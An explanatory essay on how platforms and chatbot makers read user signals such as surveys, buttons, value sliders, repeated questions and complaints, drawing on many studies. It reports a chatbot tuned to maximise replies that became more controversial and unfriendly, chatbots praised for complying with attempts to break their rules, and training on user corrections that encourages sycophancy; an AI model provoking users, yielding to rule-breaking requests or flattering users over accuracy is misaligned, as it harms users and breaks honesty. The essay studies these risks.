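Suppose TikTok shows a survey about a video to 500 talkative users and 500 quiet ones. Of the talkative users, 20% dislike the video and 10% answer, which gives 50 answers, ten of them dislikes. Of the quiet users, 60% dislike it but only 2% answer, which gives ten answers, six of them dislikes. The raw result is 16 dislikes out of 60 answers, or 27%. Counting each talkative user's answer ten times and each quiet user's answer 50 times gives 100 + 300 = 400 dislikes out of 1,000, or 40%, which is the true share.

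The correction made Yu and colleagues' predictions more accurate. Given one video that drew the answer "I don't like it" and one that did not, their basic model identified the disliked video about 74% of the time, and the corrected version 77%. But the method can only correct for differences that the second model can predict. If furious people are more likely to answer than otherwise similar calm people, the result will still overstate users' anger. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some users answer at random, perhaps to dismiss the survey.

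When the survey appears also matters. Kuaishou waits to show it until someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so people who recoil and swipe away at once never get to say why. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by also asking about skipped videos.

Even fewer people use buttons. Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. Design explains part of this. One platform increased participation up to tenfold by measures such as putting a control on each post. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% chose to do so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. If a company makes its "not interested" button hard to find, it can't conclude much from how few people press it.

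Wording can also change survey results. Several platforms got significantly different answers when they asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make other people angry. Companies can exploit this. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The question gave the company a popular justification for demoting posts it already wanted to demote. That may have been good policy, but a question chosen this way doesn't quite show what users want.

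### What "not interested" means

The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists user controls among the clear signals of what people want. People who press "not interested" rarely want to see more of the same thing, but their reasons can vary widely, and so can the best response.

People press the same button for different reasons. One person has watched too many cooking videos and is bored, but may be glad to see them again next month. Another is trying to stop gambling and may find a single betting video distressing at any time. A third likes the topic but can't stand the presenter. TikTok readily brings a topic back when someone starts watching it again, which suits the first person. For the person trying to stop gambling, one lapse can fill the feed with betting videos again, although sports betting came back less often than cooking or fitness in Kaplan and colleagues' audit.

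A follow-up question would help show why people disliked something. YouTube asks for a reason after a low rating, and TikTok's suitability survey separates "uninteresting" from "disgusting" and "hateful". But answering takes another tap, and few people make even the first one.

Other people press buttons to punish. They may report a politician's post, or mark it as unwanted, in the hope that fewer people will see it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found Twitter users reporting posts and using similar controls to help themselves or a cause. If a feed learned from these presses without safeguards, an organised group could bury the report on the hospital by disliking it together.

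As a defence, some platforms cap the influence of any one person's presses, or give each user a trust score based on how reliable their past reports have been. Facebook looked for authors who drew negative reactions from a diverse range of people, and found that this identified low-quality content. An author whom only one political camp dislikes may just be an opponent of that camp, while one who annoys everybody is more likely to be a nuisance. This rule would protect the hospital report from the hospital's friends, but it would do less to protect nurses from insults if only nurses objected to them.

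### Users who know that the feed is learning

Dana might eventually work out why her feed is full of insults and stop replying, even when she badly wants to. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that some people use a less selfish version of this tactic. Of the 100 users of recommendation platforms who were asked, 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or held back from it, to influence what other people would see.

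Engagement is harder to interpret when people know that it shapes their feeds. If they refuse to click on rage bait because a click would bring them more of it, their remaining clicks come closer to showing what they endorse. But people who like a post to support a cause are showing what they want others to see, and they may not want to see more of it themselves. A preference learner that treats all likes as personal taste will start filling their feeds with posts about those causes.

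Fedorova and colleagues studied such campaigns with a mathematical model. In the model, a platform learns only the strongest patterns in its users' tastes, so it serves the majority well and recommends popular items to a minority who would prefer something else. If enough of the majority pretend to like one of the minority's items, the pattern becomes strong enough for the platform to learn. The pretence has to be large enough to have this effect, but not so large that the platform classifies the campaigners as members of the minority.

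The researchers then simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They had 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers add little-known books to their shelves. Recommendations for readers with unusual tastes improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of a group, though, and people could use the same tactic to promote rage bait.

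The platform may have little reason to discourage such campaigns. As Fedorova and colleagues point out, a company that sells advertising benefits from extra engagement even when people engage to protest against its algorithm.

### A score for quality instead of popularity

The reader who values the hospital report has no good button to press. "Like" seems callous, "angry" is ambiguous and "dislike" is wrong. Some sites offer reactions such as "insightful" or "respect", which let readers judge a post's worth. The Knight-Georgetown Institute classes these as clear signals too.

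Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, tested a related idea, but the new signal came from a language model instead of the participants. The model gave each comment an "Expert Score" from 0 to 10, based on principles from positive psychology, the study of well-being and character. Each participant chose between comments under one of four conditions: no scores, a popularity score similar to a like count, the expert score, or both scores.

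Participants chose the comment that the language model rated higher 50.9% of the time when they saw only popularity scores, and 68.5% of the time when they also saw the model's quality scores. A visible quality score can therefore influence people's choices even when they also see the number of likes.

The experiment does not show that participants thought the higher-rated comments were better. Popularity scores also drew people towards high-scoring comments, so some participants may have been following a number in both cases, and the word "expert" probably strengthened the effect. The scoring criteria are also open to dispute, because rewarding gratitude and positive emotion could give a low score to a bereaved relative's furious comment under the hospital report and a high score to a cheerful comment that missed the point.

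If a platform used people's choices to rank comments, it could not tell from those choices alone whether users had picked a comment because they valued it or because of the score shown beside it. It could find out by hiding the score from a random group of users and comparing their choices with those of users who saw it.

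## Ranking feeds by values the user states

A "not interested" button works on one post at a time, and only after the user has seen a post they don't want. Dana could instead tell the platform what matters to her and let software judge every post by her answer. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed built for X that works this way. It uses Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values. Epstein and colleagues used the same list when they found that X amplified posts at odds with many users' values.

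### From sliders to a ranking

The user sees a slider for each value, with a short definition and sometimes a plainer name, such as "power" for dominance and "pleasure" for hedonism. Each slider runs from −1, for less of the value, to 1, for more. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post along with its images and links, and rates from 0 to 6 how strongly the post supports each value. The post's score is a weighted sum, as in an engagement feed, but the user sets the weights:

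score = weight₁ × rating₁ + weight₂ × rating₂ + … + weight₁₉ × rating₁₉

Posts with higher scores come first, and posts with equal scores stay in the order X gave them. If a user never touches the sliders, every post scores 0 and the user sees X's usual feed.

Suppose Dana sets caring to 1, pleasure to 0.5 and power to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. With invented ratings, three posts would score as follows.

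| Post | Caring | Pleasure | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the hospital that hid deaths | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Her brother's holiday photograph | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Insult to nurses | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

An engagement formula put the insult above the photograph because Dana was likely to reply to the insult. When the feed is ranked by the values she states, her likely reply doesn't count. The insult comes last, and the hospital report comes first even though it will make her angry.

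The system only reorders posts that X has already picked for the user's "For You" feed. If X never picks the hospital report, no slider setting will make it appear.

### How accurate the ratings are

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human raters on about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's ratings differed from the human average by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, while an individual rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model did worse than a typical person on only three values: stimulation, achievement and personal security.

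Caring was one of the hardest values to rate. The model's ratings were off by an average of 1.31 points, and an individual's by 1.62. Errors of that size could easily swap the hospital report and the photograph in Dana's feed.

A model's ratings can also match the average rater's and still differ from Dana's. People see different values in the same post, and the model isn't given the author's identity. "Our hard-working nurses" could be praise from one author and sarcasm from another.

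### Whether people recognised their feeds

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's feed and ranked them by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants saw the top 20 posts from this ranking beside the top 20 in X's order, both unlabeled, and said which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they could tell about half the time.

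In the second experiment, 250 people adjusted the sliders while watching a feed change, then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings in each of four new pairs. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. By the same reasoning, the lower figure means that people could tell which feed was theirs in about a quarter of cases. Moving still more sliders made little further difference.

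Neither experiment asked people which feed they would rather read. A person can recognise a feed full of caring posts and find it dull.

People's settings were only loosely related to their values. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between settings and questionnaire answers was 0.39. Some of the mismatch probably comes from people adjusting values to find posts on particular topics. In a separate study where 13 people talked through their choices, one participant turned up achievement to get more posts about AI.

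Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the value-ranked feeds and X's order, and concluded that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. Any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the posts were shuffled. X's order was therefore almost unrelated to the chosen values, which is a milder fault than working against them.

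### A larger library, applied live

Nineteen broad values leave out much of what people want from a feed, such as humour or accuracy. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer 78 values in *Alexandria*. They began with 145 from six published lists, dropped those, such as diversity of content, that nobody could identify in a single post, and merged those that usually appeared together.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people their feeds on a separate website, while Alexandria is a browser extension that re-ranks X as people use it. It collects about 70 posts, and a smaller language model rates each one as 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has selected. The extension then sorts the posts by the same kind of weighted sum. The process takes five to ten seconds and repeats as the user scrolls. In a check of 12 values, the model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a value was present.

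Ten of 12 interviewees preferred the full library to a single list. One complained that X's "not interested" button stops working after a while, because a wrong turn leads back to the same topic.

In a larger experiment, 257 people used either the full library or one of the six lists for ten minutes. Both groups tended to turn up "cheerful", "usefulness" and "wisdom", and to turn down spam. But people who chose from a single list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the full library let people choose something more precise, such as "tolerance" or "care, compassion, empathy". That is plausible, but it means a platform's conclusion about how much its users care about equality could depend heavily on how many values it lets them choose from.

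### Moving hostile political posts up and down

These studies did not measure how a re-ranked feed affects people's feelings. Several of the same researchers had done so with a different kind of ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign.

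A language model identified political posts, then checked each one for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of the average feed.

The study ran for ten days, and the first three served as a baseline. One experiment then moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. A second experiment added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. All outcomes in the table are on scales from 0 to 100.

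| Outcome, compared with an unaltered feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers compare the change in warmth to about three years of change in American attitudes. The margin of error is about two points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The version published in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports the same pattern.

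The effect on engagement is less certain. In the 2024 paper, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked posts at a rate of 4.15%, compared with 4.96% in the control group. For people who saw more hostile posts, the rate was 5.46%, compared with 4.48% in the control group. None of the differences in likes, reposts, replies or time spent was statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any effect would be small.

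That conclusion is too strong. A fall from 4.96% to 4.15% is a relative drop of 16%, which a company would notice, and the team sized the experiment to detect changes in feelings. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports, from the *Science* version, that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. This would fit the experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text and people spent less time on Facebook. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the link between hostility and engagement gives platforms a powerful incentive to do nothing.

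People can engage less with a feed and still enjoy it as much. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a study on the social network Bluesky in which a redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic political posts without spoiling people's experience.

The participants in the X experiment agreed to let the researchers alter their feeds, but the researchers chose which posts to move, using the same eight attitudes as criteria for everyone. This would have pushed down posts wanted by the journalist who monitors hostile outlets, or by someone who sincerely believes that their party compromises too much. Dana would have gained little, since an insult to nurses is not obviously an attack on a political party. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) suggests that the method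 could eventually give users more control, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Rage bait that shares the user's values

When users choose the values that rank their feed, they may also get outrage that matches those values. A fourth post in Dana's feed might declare that anyone who opposes a pay rise for nurses wants your grandmother to die alone. GPT-4o might well rate that post 6 for caring, which would put it above the hospital report.

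The ratings measure which values a post supports, and a post can support caring while being unfair and furious. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rated two posts by hand as examples for the model. One describes a child killed while carrying a white flag, and they gave it 6 for caring. That rating is sensible, and it explains why the method treats upsetting news better than a filter for anger would. But the method also ranks furious posts highly if they express their rage in terms of compassion. Milli and colleagues' simulated timelines had a similar weakness, since they kept attacks on the reader's opponents.

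Ranking by values may even put more such posts in people's feeds. When people used all 19 sliders, their feeds contained more posts expressing values of every kind. One of Alexandria's interviewees saw a lot of politics after first choosing values, and had to work out which values to turn down.

A rating of 0 for a value can mean that a post attacks the value or has nothing to do with it. For caring, the insult to nurses therefore counts the same as a weather forecast. In the worked example, the insult scored below zero only because Dana had turned down power. If she had moved only the caring slider, the insult would have tied with every unrelated post, and tied posts stay in X's order. If 15 of 270 posts expressed caring, an insult that X had ranked first would come sixteenth, still within the 20 posts that participants saw.

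Negative ratings would push the insult further down, but they would also push down some posts worth reading. A nurse might write an essay arguing that hospitals use talk of caring to keep wages low. The essay could be rated negatively because it attacks the value of caring, at least as hospitals invoke it, but Dana might be very glad to have read it.

The slider that comes closest to controlling insults is "respect", which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues define as avoiding upsetting or harming other people. In the first experiment, participants recognised feeds ranked by this value 47% of the time, no better than guessing, though only 17 people saw such a feed.

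Alexandria looks more promising here because its library includes "offensive content or behavior". Dana could set that to −1 and caring to 1. If the post about grandmothers rated 2 on both, it would score 2 − 2 = 0, while the hospital report, rated 2 for caring and 0 for offensiveness, would score 2. This works only if the model can distinguish an offensive post from a report about something offensive. Neither team measured how much rage bait its feeds contained.

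In the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, one person hoped the value sliders would show the other side's views without the rage bait. Another cared about nature but turned its slider down, because on Twitter "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it".

### Feeds that only confirm

Someone who turns up their own values and turns down opposing ones may rarely see a good argument against their views. Because values correlate with politics, sliders for tradition and equality could filter posts much as party labels would. People might lose more than they expect, because such a feed could remove posts from the other side that they would never ask for but do read, as participants did in Barrie and colleagues' mock network.

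Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge the risk but point out that engagement feeds already reinforce people's views and give them no controls to change this. They want platforms to add features that encourage people to look at a wider range of posts.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to limit how far anyone can turn a value up or down. For example, Dana might be able to cut posts about tradition to the level that the lowest tenth of users see, but no further. The second is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people approve of across groups that usually disagree. It could find posts that people on both sides appreciate, even though they express values Dana ranks low.

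A simple version of bridging would score each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. Suppose 30% of people who oppose a nurses' strike like an insulting post, but only 2% of supporters do. A hospital report gets likes from 12% of opponents and 15% of supporters. If the groups are the same size, ranking by average approval puts the insult first, with 16% to the report's 13.5%. Bridging puts the report first, with 12% to the insult's 2%.

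The calculation needs a signal of approval, such as likes or survey answers. If it used replies instead, it would count furious replies from nurses as support from the other side and might still rank the insult first.

Bridging can also hide things people ought to know. If the hospital was one party's proudest achievement, that party's supporters might dislike the report and lower its ranking. The choice of groups matters too. Left and right might both enjoy a joke about lazy nurses, and a system that measured only agreement between those two groups would promote it.

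None of these studies tested bridging. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* gives some support to the broader idea. It reports an experiment in which simple changes to how posts are sorted increased agreement and factual understanding.

### Long-term use and adoption

Nobody yet knows how such a feed affects people over the long term. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues observed people in a single session, and Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds for a week. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects on polarization might fade or build up over time.

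Kolluri and colleagues ask whether people would eventually go back to engagement ranking. If they did, that would be weaker evidence than it seems for the platforms' argument that users prefer it, because someone who switches back late in the evening shows only what they want at that hour.

X's own algorithm could also change the result. If people click more on posts that suit their values because those posts are now at the top, the algorithm might learn to supply more of them. It might just as easily learn to supply more posts like the ones among them that started arguments.

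Participants in all these studies were paid, and ordinary users seldom touch ranking controls. The extensions work only in web browsers, but many people use X on their phones. Alexandria also sends a user's feed to OpenAI for rating, which some people would refuse. Bluesky and Mastodon are easier places to start because they are more open to outside software. Piccardi (2025) writes in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* that both Bluesky and X are moving towards giving users more control.

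A large platform would probably add values to its engagement formula instead of replacing the formula. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect this because engagement ranking is profitable, and they acknowledge that companies often choose which changes to launch based on engagement. The weight on values could then be too small to change where an insulting post ranks. They also warn that a platform or a government could use the same method to impose its own values on everyone. It could do this without locking the sliders, since most people would probably leave them at the platform's settings.

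## What long conversations and repeated questions say about a chatbot's answer

Dana stayed in the thread about lazy nurses because the post annoyed her. People can also keep talking to a chatbot because its answers are bad, correcting it and asking again. Unlike hate-readers, they still hope to get something useful, but a company that counts their messages as a sign of success makes the same mistake as a feed that treats Dana's time in the thread as a sign that she wants more posts like it. Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did.

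### A fault that improved Bing's figures

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Microsoft's Bing search engine show people very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant compared with the results around them.

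Bing's executives had set long-term goals for the company's share of all searches and for revenue per search, so by these short-term figures the bug looked like a triumph. Kohavi and colleagues compare the gain to that of a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

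A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version of a search engine is better, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session should normally fall as results improve, since people find their answers sooner. That leaves sessions per user, which the experimenters chose as the key figure to increase, assuming that satisfied people come back more often.

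The team did not simply try to minimise queries per session, because that number also falls when people give up. Long sessions are ambiguous too. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) point out that someone who issues many queries may be failing to find something or happily exploring a subject. They judged that people were struggling in about 60% of long sessions.

### Counting messages

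Suppose Dana wants to check her pay for a month that included three night shifts. Assistant A gives her the right total at once. Assistant B forgets the night supplement, then adds it to every shift, then uses last year's rate, and gets the total right on the fourth attempt. In a test with many users, people would probably bring fewer tasks to B because it wastes their time. The results might look like this:

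| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| User messages per task | 1 | 4 |
| Tasks per user per week | 5 | 3 |
| User messages per week | 5 | 12 |

B scores more than twice as high as A on message count. B's users would have to cut back to about one task a week before A scored higher. Rewarding short conversations instead would not solve the problem. An assistant could also finish in one message by giving Dana a wrong total so confidently that she believed it, while a patient tutor might need twenty messages for good reasons.

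In real conversations, length is linked to frustration, but not dependably. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied how 372 developers at Google used a coding assistant over nine weeks. A language model classified the tone of every message that followed an answer. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, positive ones six, and neutral ones four.

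Part of that gap would appear even if long conversations were no worse than short ones. About 8% of the follow-up messages were negative. If every follow-up had that chance of being negative, a conversation with nine follow-ups would have a 55% chance of including at least one negative message, and a conversation with three would have a 23% chance.

In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 participants wrote down their private reactions while a chatbot helped them with everyday tasks. These reactions had no clear relation to the length of the conversation. Most people carried on with the task whether or not they liked the last answer. The researchers were paying them and gave them only ten minutes per task, so they had less reason than a frustrated developer to walk away or to persist for an hour.

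### A chatbot that tries to get another reply

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is tuned to keep people talking. They used records from BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta, to train a model that predicts whether a user will reply. Their new version of the chatbot drafted 20 responses and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of a reply.

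The share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human raters did not prefer the new responses to the old. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into writing one more message. This is the closest parallel to rage bait in research on chatbots, although nobody had instructed the chatbot to be provocative. The percentages seem to come from only about 200 responses per version, so the increase in unfriendly ones could be due to chance.

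The effect depended on which kind of reply the team was trying to get. When the team chose responses likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% of the responses were controversial and 6% were unfriendly, and raters preferred them to the original chatbot's. Raters also preferred responses chosen to get replies of at least 20 words, although 12.5% of those responses were unfriendly. Long replies can therefore be a useful signal, even though some are tirades.

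Joy also has drawbacks as a target. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may discourage people from talking about injustice or other serious matters. Someone furious about the hospital that hid patients' deaths may want to discuss it, and a good conversation would not sound joyful.

### Repeated questions

For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. Many of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes an assistant called Yuanbao. They found most of the signs with simple rules, then had a language model check the matches.

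| Sign | How the researchers detected it | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Wording very similar to the previous question | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing | Wording very similar to the previous question | 4,773 |
| Skim | A new message too soon after a long answer | 756 |
| Complaint | Fixed patterns of words that express dissatisfaction | 199 |
| Dismissal | Fixed patterns of words that express dissatisfaction | 187 |
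| Dislike | A press of the dislike button | 65 |

An answer counted as skimmed only if the next message arrived within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per unit of the answer's length. If the unit is a character, the limit for a 100-character answer is 15 seconds.

There were 159 repeats for every dislike. Repeats and rephrasings together make up 93% of the signs, so any estimate of how often the assistant failed depends mainly on what a repeat means. Repeats can be useful evidence even if they rarely mean failure. If only one in 100 came from a dissatisfied user, that would still be about 103 cases, more than the number of dislikes.

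But people repeat themselves for other reasons. The assistant also offers small talk and role-play, where someone may ask for a joke, enjoy it and ask for another in the same words. A person planning a trip may ask about tomorrow's weather in Beijing and then in Shanghai, changing only one word. Others may tap "send" twice, or ask again to see whether the answer changes. The language model's check may have removed some of these cases.

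Three people with customer service experience tested the labels in the finished benchmark. Each judged 50 answers, half labelled good and half bad, without seeing the labels. They agreed with the labels 66% to 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The test covered good and bad answers in general, so it does not show how many repeats were complaints.

### What a follow-up message can add

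A click on an insulting post doesn't show why the person clicked, but an unhappy chatbot user often explains what went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The chatbot answers yes and adds that water is wet. The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The objection shows that the answer was bad and which part of it was wrong.

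Their method uses the objection without a human rater. The model looks at its original answer again, this time with the objection in view, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word. The learning signal for a word is:

log(probability with the objection) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the chatbot had a 60% chance of continuing after "YES" without the objection and a 3% chance with it. The signal is the natural logarithm of 0.03 ÷ 0.60, or about −3, so training makes the continuation much less likely. If the objection hardly changes the probability of "YES" itself, the signal for "YES" is close to zero and training has little effect on that probability.

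Users' messages also provide more evidence than feedback buttons do. In the Google study, about 8% of all messages had a positive or negative tone, while developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the software's classification matched theirs 75% of the time. At first the software classified pasted error reports as angry messages, so the team had to separate what developers wrote from computer output.

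Most dissatisfaction still goes unsaid. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases in participants' private notes but only 450 in their messages. For example, a nervous first-time traveller found a packing checklist too generic but simply asked for a more structured plan, so someone reading the transcript would think the traveller was making progress.

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can detect when a user was dissatisfied with an answer. They used 824 messages to ChatGPT, of which 17.8% followed an answer that the user had privately marked as dissatisfying. The standard score is roughly the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. The best detectors scored about 33%, compared with about 17.8% for random guessing.

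Some detectors of user dissatisfaction improved when they could compare a message with the user's previous one. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, then wrote only "SHORTER", which is easier to recognise as a complaint when read alongside the longer request. More context could also mislead detectors. When another user replied to an explanation of a search function with an unrelated line of code, a detector that could see the explanation mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction.

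### Why training on complaints gave mixed results

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains everyday use of OpenAI's models, while LMSYS comes largely from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers read about 110 conversations and labelled each message after the first. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

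That is far above the 8% in the Google study, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Nam and colleagues looked for emotion. Liu and colleagues counted a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, because the first plot didn't fully meet the user's needs. Jin and colleagues might have classed the same request as an extension of the task, a category that covered 57% of their participants' messages. Depending on the definition it chose, a company could report that its users are nearly always or hardly ever dissatisfied.

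Praise was rarer, and Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the messages that led to praise were attempts to make the chatbot break its rules. A system that learned to repeat whatever users praised would become easier to misuse.

The team therefore concentrated on complaints. They selected questions whose original answers had drawn a complaint, and a stronger model wrote new answers, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. For comparison, they also trained both models on new answers to random questions. The table shows the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better.

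| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint produced the best scores on the short questions but the worst scores among the trained models on the hard ones. Vicuna did worse on WildBench than it had with no extra training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already spell out what the user wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Poor detection may also have contributed, because the software that picked out feedback for the training data had found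 only 36% of the feedback in hand-labelled conversations.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was better than it appeared in the tests. They asked models to improve answers that users had complained about in real conversations. When given the complaint, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

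Another language model then compared the two improved answers without seeing the complaint. When only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Liu and colleagues had seen something similar in a comparison based on LMSYS, where the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the scoring model could see the complaint and 19% when it couldn't.

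This plausibly explains part of the disappointing results, but the explanation depends on another model's labels for which problems were fixed. On real conversations, those labels agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher (0.81) on answers the team had deliberately spoiled, and complaints helped models fix those answers too.

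Many complaints also apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of feedback that would hold for anyone asking the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but a chatbot that learned from it to give everyone vegan recipes would annoy most people who ask for a pasta recipe.

### Silence

Dana will probably close the app without another word if it gives her the right figure for her pay, but she may do the same if the figure is wrong and she gives up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint. A system that treated silence as satisfaction would count those failures as successes.

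*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, found that short thank-yous often came at the end of successful exchanges. But plenty of satisfied people don't thank software, so the absence of thanks means little. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of people who stopped after one answer whether they got what they needed. It could also check whether they came back, though return visits are imperfect evidence too.

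### Users who correct a right answer

Complaints can be wrong too. One person quoted in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told ChatGPT, "my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong", but a friend's score is weak evidence about any particular question. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle error.

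A training method that treats every user correction as valid would encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a chatbot says the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user insists it is Sydney. Under the method of Buening and colleagues, the effect depends on whether the objection changes the probability the model assigns to "Canberra". If the probability stays the same, the learning signal for that word is zero and the objection does no harm. If it falls, training will make the correct answer less likely next time.

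Checking the complaint against another source is safer. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that looks for corrections, repetition and abandoned conversations. The system treats its diagnosis of each failure as a guess. Before it recommends a change to the assistant's instructions or reference documents, it checks them for errors, and a person reviews the recommendation. The published test used 75 simulated conversations, so it is unclear how well the system handles real users who are confident but wrong.

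### Arguing with a chatbot for sport

There is very little evidence on whether people quarrel with chatbots the way they hate-read columnists. In the Google study, about 70 of 36,000 messages (0.2%) were extremely negative. Those users were professionals at work, so the rate could be higher elsewhere. The negative messages seem to have come from real frustration with code that didn't work. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, frustrated messages were among the strongest signs that a person would soon stop using the chatbot, whereas someone enjoying a fight would keep using it.

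Some motives for angry replies on social media are weaker in a private chat. Dana answered the stranger partly for the benefit of other readers, and she wanted to defend nurses. A chatbot has no followers to persuade, and nobody else sees the user win. Relief may still be a motive, since people may find it easier to vent to a machine than to a person. Users on the LMSYS site who tried to make chatbots break their rules may have treated it as a contest, but praising a chatbot for complying is hardly hostile.

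None of these researchers asked people whether they were arguing for fun. The answer would matter to a preference learner, because a hostile conversation can be what someone wants. A law student might ask a chatbot to defend a position she detests and attack every point it makes for an hour. Software that scores tone would record the conversation as a failure, even if it left her better prepared for court.

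## What thumbs-up ratings and return visits reward in chatbots

Dana's reply to the post about lazy nurses didn't show whether she approved of it. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is much clearer evidence of approval, because people rarely give one to something that disgusts them. Training a chatbot on ratings therefore avoids the basic mistake of counting an outraged click as approval.

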